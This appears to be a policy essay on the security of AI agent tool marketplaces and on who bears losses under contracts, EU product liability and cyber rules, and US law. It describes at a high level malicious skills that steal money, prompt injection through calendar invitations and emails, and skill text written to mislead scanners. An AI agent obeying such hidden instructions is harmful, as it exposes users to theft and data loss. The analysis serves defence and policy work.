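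Anthropic's documentation invites Claude Code users to browse "reviewed connectors" in its directory. The company's security page says it reviews connectors against its listing criteria but "does not security-audit or manage any MCP server", and tells users to verify that they trust each server before connecting it. A non-expert who sees the word "reviewed" could easily think that Anthropic has already done that verification.

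Anthropic's caution has a practical reason: many connectors are remote servers, and their operators can change the code at any time without sending Anthropic a new version. An audit would apply only to the code running on the day it took place. Anthropic could still test servers periodically, or say on each listing what its review covered.

OpenAI opened its ChatGPT app directory to outside submissions in December 2025. Its rules at launch required developers to verify their identity, publish a privacy policy and label tools that could change data or send it elsewhere. OpenAI reviewed each app before listing it, and developers had to resubmit an app to change its tools' names or descriptions. The resubmission rule prevents a developer from adding hidden instructions to an approved description without another review, but a remote server can still change its behavior while the description stays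 the same.

An MCP server can reach a user without anyone having promised to examine its code. npm lets the author publish the package, the MCP Registry confirms the author's name, and Anthropic checks the connector against its criteria. Each operator describes its own part accurately, but a user who sees the server in all three places may think three organisations have vouched for its safety.

### Agent marketplaces and older stores

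| Control | Browser extension stores | App stores | Package registries | Agent marketplaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher identity | Developer account with two-step verification | Developer account, increasingly with verified identity | Account, with two-factor login on PyPI and for many npm publishers | GitHub account on ClawHub; control of a name in the MCP Registry; verified identity at OpenAI |
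| Review before listing | Automated, with staff for riskier cases | Apps and updates | Mostly none | Automated on ClawHub; listing criteria at Anthropic and OpenAI; no code review in the MCP Registry |
| Isolation | Browser sandbox | Phone sandbox | None | Depends on the agent platform; off by default in OpenClaw |
| Declared permissions | Chrome enforces them | The phone enforces them | Mostly none | ClawHub compares them with the contents, but plugins run with OpenClaw's full privileges |
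| Update checks | Every update, with a new prompt for significant new permissions | Updates go through review | Scanning and optional waiting periods | Every ClawHub release; remote servers can change without one |
| Removal | Can disable installed copies | Can disable installed copies | Stops new downloads | ClawHub stops new downloads; the MCP Registry removes the listing |
| Provenance | Developer account | Developer account | Optional signed record of source and build | Source version for ClawHub plugins |

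ClawHub now checks releases more thoroughly before publication than npm or PyPI, but its records of where a release came from are less developed. NVIDIA counts a skill as verified only if it is scanned, documented and signed. It requires a signature so that users can detect later changes. As of June, ClawHub had proposed signing but not introduced it.

Agent marketplaces differ most from app stores in isolation and permissions. A phone's sandbox still limits what a malicious app can do if reviewers miss it. On an ordinary OpenClaw installation, a malicious skill that ClawScan misses may have access to everything the user can reach. VirusTotal (2026) describes the potential damage without a sandbox as "basically your entire system". ClawHub's scanners therefore have to be right much more often than a phone store's reviewers to give users the same protection.

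### What a store cannot inspect

Rules like Chrome's bans on obfuscated and remotely hosted code would help with skills. OpenClaw's *Acceptable usage* already forbids obfuscated install commands and commands that download a script and run it immediately, both of which ClawHavoc used. But the harmful part of a skill may be an ordinary sentence, such as "always use the referral link". This instruction could be honest in a skill that discloses its referral fees and dishonest in one that claims to give neutral advice.

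Language-model reviewers can compare a skill's instructions with its stated purpose, which antivirus scanners can't do, and they should improve as models do. But they have to read the text they are judging, so an attacker can write parts of a skill to mislead them. In April, Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) described a new generation of attacks that use a skill's normal functions instead of breaking through defences. Tencent makes one of the scanners, but Unit 42's two financial skills support its point.

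A marketplace also reviews tools one at a time, while their effects depend on what else the user has installed. Neither Google Calendar nor Desktop Commander was malicious in LayerX's demonstration, and a reviewer could correctly have approved each of them. ClawHub's 67,453 skills make about 2.3 billion possible pairs, before counting MCP servers from elsewhere. No marketplace could test every pair, but an agent platform only has to consider the few tools on one person's computer.

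A tool that isn't itself malicious can still deliver hostile content, such as a stranger's calendar invitation, that didn't exist when the marketplace reviewed the tool. Anthropic warns users that servers which fetch outside content can expose them to prompt injection. Nearly every email, calendar or web tool fetches outside content.

### What each side can fix

| Problem | What a marketplace can do | What needs a change in the agent platform |
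|---|---|---|
| Known malware in a skill | Scan, block and remove it | Limit the damage if the scan misses it |
| A tool that imitates another | Check who controls the name | Show the publisher clearly at installation |
| A harmful update | Check each version before release | Keep the approved version until the user or a reviewer accepts the new one |
| Instructions that a skill downloads later | Ban or label such skills | Treat downloaded text as untrusted |
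| Two safe tools that are dangerous together | Label what each tool can do | Check the combination on the user's computer |
| A hostile email or invitation | Nothing | Restrict what the agent can do after reading it |

Marketplaces deal best with problems that many users share. If ClawHub identifies a malicious release, it can protect everyone who hasn't installed that release without requiring them to decide anything. Better scanning and faster responses to published research would probably have prevented much of the harm from ClawHavoc and omnicogg. Problems that depend on a particular user's tools or messages would remain even if the marketplace contained no malicious tools.

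Some improvements need marketplaces and agent platforms to cooperate. For example, a marketplace could label tools by whether they read outside content, run commands or send data. An agent platform could use these labels to detect when a new tool completes a dangerous combination and block the connection by default, though the labels would be of little use to most people browsing the marketplace. OpenClaw's maintainers run both a marketplace and a platform, so they could build this more easily than the maintainers of the MCP Registry, who have no control over the platforms that use its listings.

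They could also do more for people who have already installed a bad tool. OpenClaw's *How it works* says OpenClaw records where each tool came from so that it can find updates, and ClawHub attaches its verdicts to particular versions. OpenClaw could regularly check installed tools against those verdicts and stop loading any version ClawHub has found malicious. A user who disagreed with a verdict could turn the tool back on, which would fit the maintainers' emphasis on users owning their machines. Someone who had installed omnicogg before ClawHub removed it would then learn about the problem without following security news.

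## Who bears the loss under contracts and law

A thief who takes a user's money through a skill like omnicogg owes it back but is usually impossible to find. The user is then left to seek repayment from the companies that made the agent platform, listed the tool or moved the money. Any claim against the platform depends first on the contract the user accepted.

### What users agree to

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated in November, make users responsible for whatever an agent does or shares on their behalf, including any purchases it makes. Users must set suitable limits and review the agent's actions. OpenAI also tells them to monitor their accounts and raise any errors with their bank or payment provider.

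Under OpenAI's terms, users add third-party apps at their "own risk". OpenAI says these apps are "not developed or verified by OpenAI" and reserves the right to review them but doesn't promise to. OpenAI reviewed each app before listing it when its app directory opened, but under these terms users can't treat that review as a promise. App makers have a separate contract with OpenAI, the *App Developer Terms* (2025).

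Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) similarly make users outside Europe responsible for "all Actions", which include changing software and interacting with other systems. These users also use third-party integrations at their own risk. The 2025 version for the European Economic Area and Switzerland repeats both rules, but states that customers keep their legal right to a service that is of satisfactory quality and fit for its purpose.

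Businesses sign different contracts. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic is not responsible for third-party features a customer chooses to use. It will defend customers against claims that they infringed someone's intellectual property, but makes no similar promise about security losses.

All these contracts limit what the company has to pay. The limits for OpenAI's consumers outside Europe are in OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026).

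| Contract | Most the company will pay |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumers outside Europe | $100 or the last 12 months' payments for the service, whichever is greater |
| Anthropic, consumers outside Europe | $100 or the last six months' payments, whichever is greater |
| Anthropic, consumers in the European Economic Area and Switzerland | €100 or the last six months' payments, whichever is greater, except where the law forbids a limit |
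| Anthropic, businesses | The last 12 months' fees, with no compensation for lost profits or data |

If someone outside Europe paid $20 a month for a year and then had $4,000 stolen through a tool, they could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic, and only if they first showed that the company was liable. For businesses that use test features, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* set the limit at $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less.

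Other clauses make small claims harder to pursue. OpenAI bars class actions and requires most disputes to go to private arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days, though users can still go to a small claims court. Outside Europe, Anthropic's consumer terms require users to cover the company's costs if someone else sues over their use of the service, while OpenAI requires this only of businesses.

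OpenClaw's open-source licence excludes any warranty or liability.

### The case for user responsibility

Users choose which tools to install, which accounts to connect and what to ask for. The maker of an agent that runs on someone's own computer can't see everything else on that machine, and most people wouldn't want it to. If the maker had to repay every loss, it would raise prices for everyone, so careful users would help pay for losses caused by careless ones.

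Developers of free software have a further defence against liability. A volunteer who earns nothing from a program can't insure its users against losses, and might stop publishing rather than risk a lawsuit. Companies could also react to liability by blocking tools they hadn't approved. That would protect some people but end much of the experimentation that made OpenClaw popular.

These arguments work well when someone knowingly turns off a protection or installs a program from an unknown source. They are weaker for the calendar attack that LayerX demonstrated, which the user could hardly have foreseen. The argument from free software doesn't apply to a company that charges a subscription. Liability could also encourage useful innovation, since a maker that has to cover losses from theft has a reason to build a better sandbox.

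### Who can prevent a loss most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should instead generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to pay for prevention whenever it costs less than the accidents.

Suppose a platform has 100,000 users, who together lose $1 million a year to malicious tools. The maker could prevent half of this loss with a sandbox that costs $200,000 a year. Users could prevent the same half by each spending an hour a year inspecting tools. If their time is worth $14.50 an hour, these inspections would cost $1.45 million a year.

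If the users bear the losses, they won't inspect their tools, because inspection would cost them far more than the $500,000 it would save. The maker also has little financial reason to build the sandbox, apart from its reputation. If the maker bears the losses, it builds the sandbox, which leaves it $300,000 better off.

Calabresi's test favours making platforms pay for many losses, but not all of them. A marketplace can block known malware more cheaply than anyone else. However, a bank may be best placed to stop an unusual payment, and a user who starts Claude Code in bypass mode on a computer full of private files could have avoided the danger at no cost.

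Who can observe the risk also matters. *Fortress and Gatekeeper* (Chen and Anwar, 2026) examines a November 2025 theft of customer data from Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used. OpenAI had to notify its customers even though the attacker didn't break into its systems. It also stopped using Mixpanel and raised its security requirements for suppliers. Chen and Anwar argue that customers trust the company they can see, and that this trust extends to suppliers they never chose and can't assess.

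The paper's argument applies to tools that a platform includes or recommends. It is weaker for a tool the user found elsewhere, because the user chose that tool, as OpenAI chose Mixpanel. The paper develops its theory from a single case, so it doesn't show how often customers misplace their trust.

### Herley's calculation

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, explained in 2009 why ignoring security advice can be rational. His paper, *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities*, compares the time that advice takes with the harm it prevents:

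1. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users each year, and each victim spends 10 hours clearing up.
2. The average cost is 0.1 hours, or 360 seconds, per user per year.
3. Spread over 365 days, that is just under one second a day.

Advice that takes each user more than a second a day therefore wastes more time than the attack does, even if it works perfectly.

Herley also estimated the cost of reading web addresses to avoid phishing. He valued the time of 180 million American internet users at $14.50 an hour, twice the minimum wage. At that rate, one minute a day each would cost $15.9 billion a year, more than 250 times his estimate of about $60 million a year in direct losses from phishing.

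The same method works for agent skills. Expert reviewers took 15 to 30 minutes to review each skill, and one study confirmed about one skill in 630 as malicious. Someone who installs ten skills at random therefore has about a 1.6% chance of getting a malicious one. If a malicious skill would steal $4,000, the expected loss from installing all ten is about $63.

| | Time | Cost at $14.50 an hour |
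|---|---|---|
| Review ten skills once | 2.5 to 5 hours | $36 to $73 |
| Review ten skills every month for a year | 30 to 60 hours | $435 to $870 |

A single review would roughly break even if the reviewer caught every malicious skill, but even experts miss some. Reviewing every update costs about 7 to 14 times the expected loss. A non-expert would take longer and catch less, and so has good reason to skip both kinds of review.

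The calculation depends on averages, though. A family that loses $4,000 could miss the rent, which is much worse than thousands of people losing a few cents each. Skills that change often may also be riskier than a single count suggests. Herley's reasoning supports precautions that take almost no time, such as keeping savings in an account the agent can't reach. It also shows that telling users to inspect everything is an expensive way to prevent losses, though it doesn't prove that platforms should pay for them.

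### Shared responsibility

Cloud computing companies divide security work with their customers. Amazon Web Services, for example, protects its data centres, hardware and underlying software. Its customers look after their data, decide who has access and configure the services they rent. The division is clear enough for a company to assign each task to someone on its staff.

Even large companies make mistakes in the security they are responsible for. In 2019 an attacker got through a misconfigured firewall that the bank Capital One ran on Amazon's cloud, and took data on about 106 million people. A US regulator fined the bank $80 million.

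The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, applies the idea to agents. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) divides the work among five groups:

- Model developers assess general risks and defend against prompt injection.
- Deployers, who offer agents to users, provide sandboxes, restrict access and monitor behaviour.
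- Tool and harness providers supply the parts that others build into agents.
- Outside services, such as online shops, may be able to detect what an agent has authority to do.
- Users decide what the agent is for and which permissions it gets.

The brief's description of tool providers includes no security task, although malicious or carelessly built tools are one of the three main dangers it discusses. The brief also doesn't say who should pay when one of the groups fails.

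The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that some users have more skill than others, and that people who click through approvals may create an "illusion of oversight". It recommends matching security guidance to what each group directly controls. By that standard, a household should get only a few simple security tasks.

Microsoft assigns more detailed work to developers who use its Agent Framework. They must treat whatever the model passes to a tool as untrusted and check it, for example by confirming that a file path leads to a permitted folder. They must also limit how much text an agent accepts and how often people can use it, because Microsoft can't know what is reasonable for each application. A professional developer can do these things and test whether they work.

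A household usually has nobody to do the security work that platforms assign to customers. A company can appoint an administrator, keep logs and buy insurance, and a large one can negotiate its contract. At home, whoever installs the agent typically accepts the defaults and learns of an attack only after money has been stolen. Other people who use the computer may not have agreed to any terms. Sharing responsibility makes sense for a household only if the platform's default settings already provide most of the protection and the user has to act only to give the agent more power.

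### The European Product Liability Directive

European law will soon override some of these contracts. The European Union's Product Liability Directive (*Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof that they were negligent. It covers software, including AI systems, whether people install it or use it online. Contracts can't exclude or cap this liability.

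According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It applies only to products that reach the market after that date, so rules from 1985 still govern older ones. However, a software update that substantially changes a product's purpose and risks can count as a new product.

Only individuals can claim, and they normally have to prove three things.

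The directive covers death, injury, damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used for work, even data the owner also uses privately. If an agent deletes family photos, the owner can claim the cost of recovering them unless a free backup exists. The directive doesn't cover money lost without other damage, which lawyers call pure economic loss.

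A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts consider how the maker presented the product and how people could foreseeably use it, including the mistakes they make when they aren't concentrating. A platform could therefore have difficulty defending a design that relies on users to read the hundredth permission prompt as carefully as the first. A warning doesn't make an unsafe product safe. A security vulnerability can itself be a defect.

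The defect must have caused the damage, which is hard to show for an agent whose decisions even its developer can't fully explain. Courts can therefore order the maker to disclose evidence. If proof is still excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the damage.

A maker is no less liable when a criminal exploits the defect, but a court can reduce its liability if the victim was negligent, for example by not installing a security update. A maker escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available. Prompt injection is so well known that this defence looks unlikely to succeed.

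A manufacturer can be liable for a third-party add-on if it authorised the add-on's supply or presented it as part of the product. The European Union gives the example of a smart television sold as including a video app that the buyer downloads later from another company. The television's maker is also liable for defects in the app. But making an add-on technically possible, or recommending a brand, isn't enough to make a manufacturer liable. An agent platform would therefore probably not be liable for every MCP server just because it supports MCP, but it might be liable for a connector it advertises as a feature of its own product.

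An online marketplace is liable under the directive only if it led an average consumer to believe that it, or a trader under its control, was supplying the product, and then failed to promptly identify a responsible business in the European Union.

The directive may not cover skills, because it doesn't treat information as a product and a skill can consist entirely of written instructions. A court could decide that instructions an agent carries out are closer to software than to an e-book, but the directive doesn't settle this.

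### The open-source exception

The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Putting code in a public repository doesn't make its author liable. The exclusion doesn't apply if the supplier charges for the software, or provides it in exchange for personal data used for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

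OpenClaw is free and backed by a foundation, so its maintainers would probably qualify for the exception. A company that built OpenClaw into a product it sold would be liable for defects in the whole product, including OpenClaw's code. This seems fair, because the company earns money from the software and can test it before selling it. But people who install OpenClaw themselves would have no claim under the directive, although they may need the protection just as much.

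### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Product Liability Directive compensates people after a loss, while the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act tries to prevent losses by regulating how manufacturers design and maintain products. It covers hardware and software sold in the European Union, and takes effect in stages:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The act entered into force |
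| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and severe incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | The main duties on design, default settings and updates |

Manufacturers must send a first warning to the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and further details within 72 hours. From December 2027, the products they sell must also have secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities. Manufacturers must check third-party components and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years.

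The duty to provide secure defaults could change agent platforms considerably. A company would struggle to defend a consumer agent that ran every command without a sandbox or review, at least if the company's own risk assessment had identified prompt injection as a risk. Like the British code for app stores, the act places its duties on businesses rather than users. Unlike the code, it is binding, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches.

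Open-source projects have lighter duties. The act created the role of open-source software steward for organisations, such as foundations, that provide lasting support for free software intended for commercial use. A steward must have a security policy, encourage developers to report and handle vulnerabilities, and cooperate with the authorities. It also has some reporting duties, but the authorities can't fine it. The OpenClaw Foundation might count as a steward. If it does, it won't have to meet the secure-default rule for manufacturers, so OpenClaw could keep running commands without asking the user.

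The act doesn't give victims compensation directly. But under the Product Liability Directive, courts presume that a product is defective if it doesn't meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Once the main duties apply, someone whose photos an agent deleted could use an insecure default as evidence of a defect.

### American law

The United States has no equivalent of either European law. Product liability is mostly state law, and courts have often treated software as a service or as information instead of a product. That is beginning to change. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim over the Character.AI chatbot proceed. But that case concerned a teenager's death, and many states don't allow product liability claims for purely financial losses. Courts also generally enforce contractual limits on liability unless the limits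 are grossly unfair.

Marketplaces have further protection under Section 230, a law that shields online services from liability for content that others provide. A federal court relied largely on that law in 2022 when it dismissed *Diep v. Apple*, a suit by people who had lost cryptocurrency to a fake wallet from the App Store. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2024. The operator of an agent marketplace would probably invoke Section 230 if users sued over a malicious tool.

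American law is less settled on what happens when an agent does something its user didn't want. Most states have adopted a uniform law under which software can make a binding contract even if no person reviewed the transaction. A hotel could therefore try to hold a user to a booking their agent made. It is much less clear whether the user is bound if a hidden instruction caused the booking and the hotel knew nothing about it.

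Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they weren't negligent or that someone else was to blame. The rule applies to a person whose agent harms a stranger as well as to the company that developed the agent.

There doesn't appear to be a published American ruling on who pays when a third party tricks an agent into spending its user's money. One court order dealt with a different question, who can let an agent into a website. In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from customers' Amazon accounts. The customers had allowed the agent in but Amazon had not, and the judge found that Amazon was likely to win on that point. An appeals court soon put the order on hold.

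### One emptied account

Suppose a non-expert user pays $20 a month for an agent platform and installs a budgeting tool from its marketplace. The listing looks professional and the tool works. Two weeks later an update takes 4,000 dollars or euros from the user's account.

Whether the user gets the money back depends first on how it was transferred. EU payment rules and the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act both protect people against transfers they didn't authorise.

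| What the tool did | In the European Union | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Copied the bank password, which a thief then used | The bank refunds all but €50 at most, unless the user was grossly negligent | The user usually loses at most $50 after a prompt report, but can lose $500 or more after a late one |
| Made the agent pay through a bank connection the user had set up | Depends on whether the user consented to the payment | Uncertain, because the user gave the agent access |
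| Emptied a cryptocurrency wallet | Usually no refund | Usually no refund |

The agent's payment is the hardest case. The user never meant to send the money, but did give the agent the means to send it. American law generally doesn't treat a transfer as unauthorised if the customer gave the sender access to the account and hadn't yet told the bank to block them. Lawmakers wrote that rule for people, and a court would have to decide how it applies to software. In Europe, a bank would point to any confirmation the user gave on their phone as evidence that they authorised the payment.

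If the bank refuses, the user has little chance against the platform. The contract makes the user responsible for the agent's actions and for the choice of tool. In the United States, the limit on liability would reduce even a successful claim to about $100, since the user has paid only a few months' fees. The European directive would override that limit, but it doesn't apply because the user has lost only money. If the same tool had also destroyed the user's family photos, the directive could cover the cost of recovering them, but still not the 4,000 euros.

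A European user could try to bring a claim under other national laws, such as negligence or consumer law. The claim would be stronger if the platform had called the tool safe or broken a promise about its own sandbox.

In the European Union, a service that hosts other people's material can lose its legal protection if it learns that something is illegal and doesn't act quickly. If a security company had reported the budgeting tool two months earlier, as JFrog did with omnicogg, the user would have a much better argument against the marketplace. In the United States, Section 230 might protect the marketplace even then.

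So in the first case the bank pays, although it had nothing to do with the tool. This protects the user and gives the bank a reason to block suspicious transfers. But the marketplace could probably have stopped the update more cheaply, and it has no direct financial reason to stop such updates unless the bank can recover the money from it.
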